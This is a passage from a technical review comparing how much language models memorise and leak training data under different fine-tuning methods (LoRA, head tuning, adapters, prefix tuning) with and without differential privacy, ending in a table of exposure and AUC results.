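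Memorisation also seems to depend on which parameters are trained. Savine found more memorisation when LoRA changed the value and output matrices of the attention layers than when it changed the query and key matrices. This makes sense, because the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. However, changing the value and output matrices may also make the task easier to learn. Savine found more memorisation in models with lower perplexity, so it is unclear how much of the difference is specific to memorisation.

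The results for head fine-tuning are harder to reconcile, because it leaked heavily in GPT-2 but had some of the lowest exposures in Pythia. One difference is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its last layer and its input embeddings, while Pythia uses separate ones. Training GPT-2's head can therefore also change how the model represents a secret's tokens in its input. Repetition may also matter, since the GPT-2 secret had 50 copies. So does the type of test, because head fine-tuning in Pythia had the highest AUC of all on SAMSum at ε = 8 despite its low exposures.

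The canaries may be poorly suited to LoRA. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests, the most detectable emails were less strange at low LoRA ranks than at high ones, so testing with random tokens may underestimate what a rank-8 adapter can memorise. The choice of canary prefix also affected how the methods ranked in Pythia. With random prefixes on familiar data, prefix tuning was far more exposed than LoRA, but with invisible characters the two were about equal. Changing only the canaries, as Panda and colleagues did, can make a larger difference than most changes of fine-tuning method. A fair comparison would therefore try several kinds of canary and judge each method by the kind it memorises best.

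This objection does not apply to every result that favours LoRA. LoRA's lower AUCs on SAMSum were measured on ordinary text, and Ma and colleagues found that LoRA also memorised fewer flipped labels. For data that appears once, LoRA probably leaks less than full fine-tuning in many ordinary runs. Under DP, the differences are smaller and much less certain.

### Results side by side

Scores can be compared across a row but not between studies. Marek and colleagues used the shadow model to calculate their AUCs, so the doubts above apply to those at ε = 0.1.

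| Study and test | ε | Full | Head | LoRA | Adapters | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues, exposure on Wikipedia (maximum 19.9) | No DP | 1.4 | 10.8 | – | 0.8 small, 14.5 large | – |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues, TPR at 10% FPR on Wikipedia | No DP | 19% | 82% | – | 15% small, 17% large | – |
| Ma and colleagues, AUC on film reviews | No DP | 0.59 | – | 0.52 | 0.53 | – |
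| Ma and colleagues, flipped QNLI labels reproduced | No DP | 60% | – | Below 40% | Below 40% | – |
| Marek and colleagues, exposure of random prefixes on familiar data (maximum 8) | No DP | 6.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | – | 7.4 |
| The same test | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | – | 1.6 |
| The same test | 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – | 1.4 |
| Marek and colleagues, AUC on SAMSum | No DP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | – | 1.00 |
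| The same test | 8 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.62 |
| The same test | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 | – | 0.63 |
| Du and colleagues, exposure of a repeated code | No DP | Maximum | – | Maximum | – | Much lower |
| Du and colleagues, AUC on news articles | No DP | 0.98 | – | Above 0.80 | – | About 0.60 |
| The same test | With DP | About 0.58 | – | About 0.58 | – | About 0.58 |
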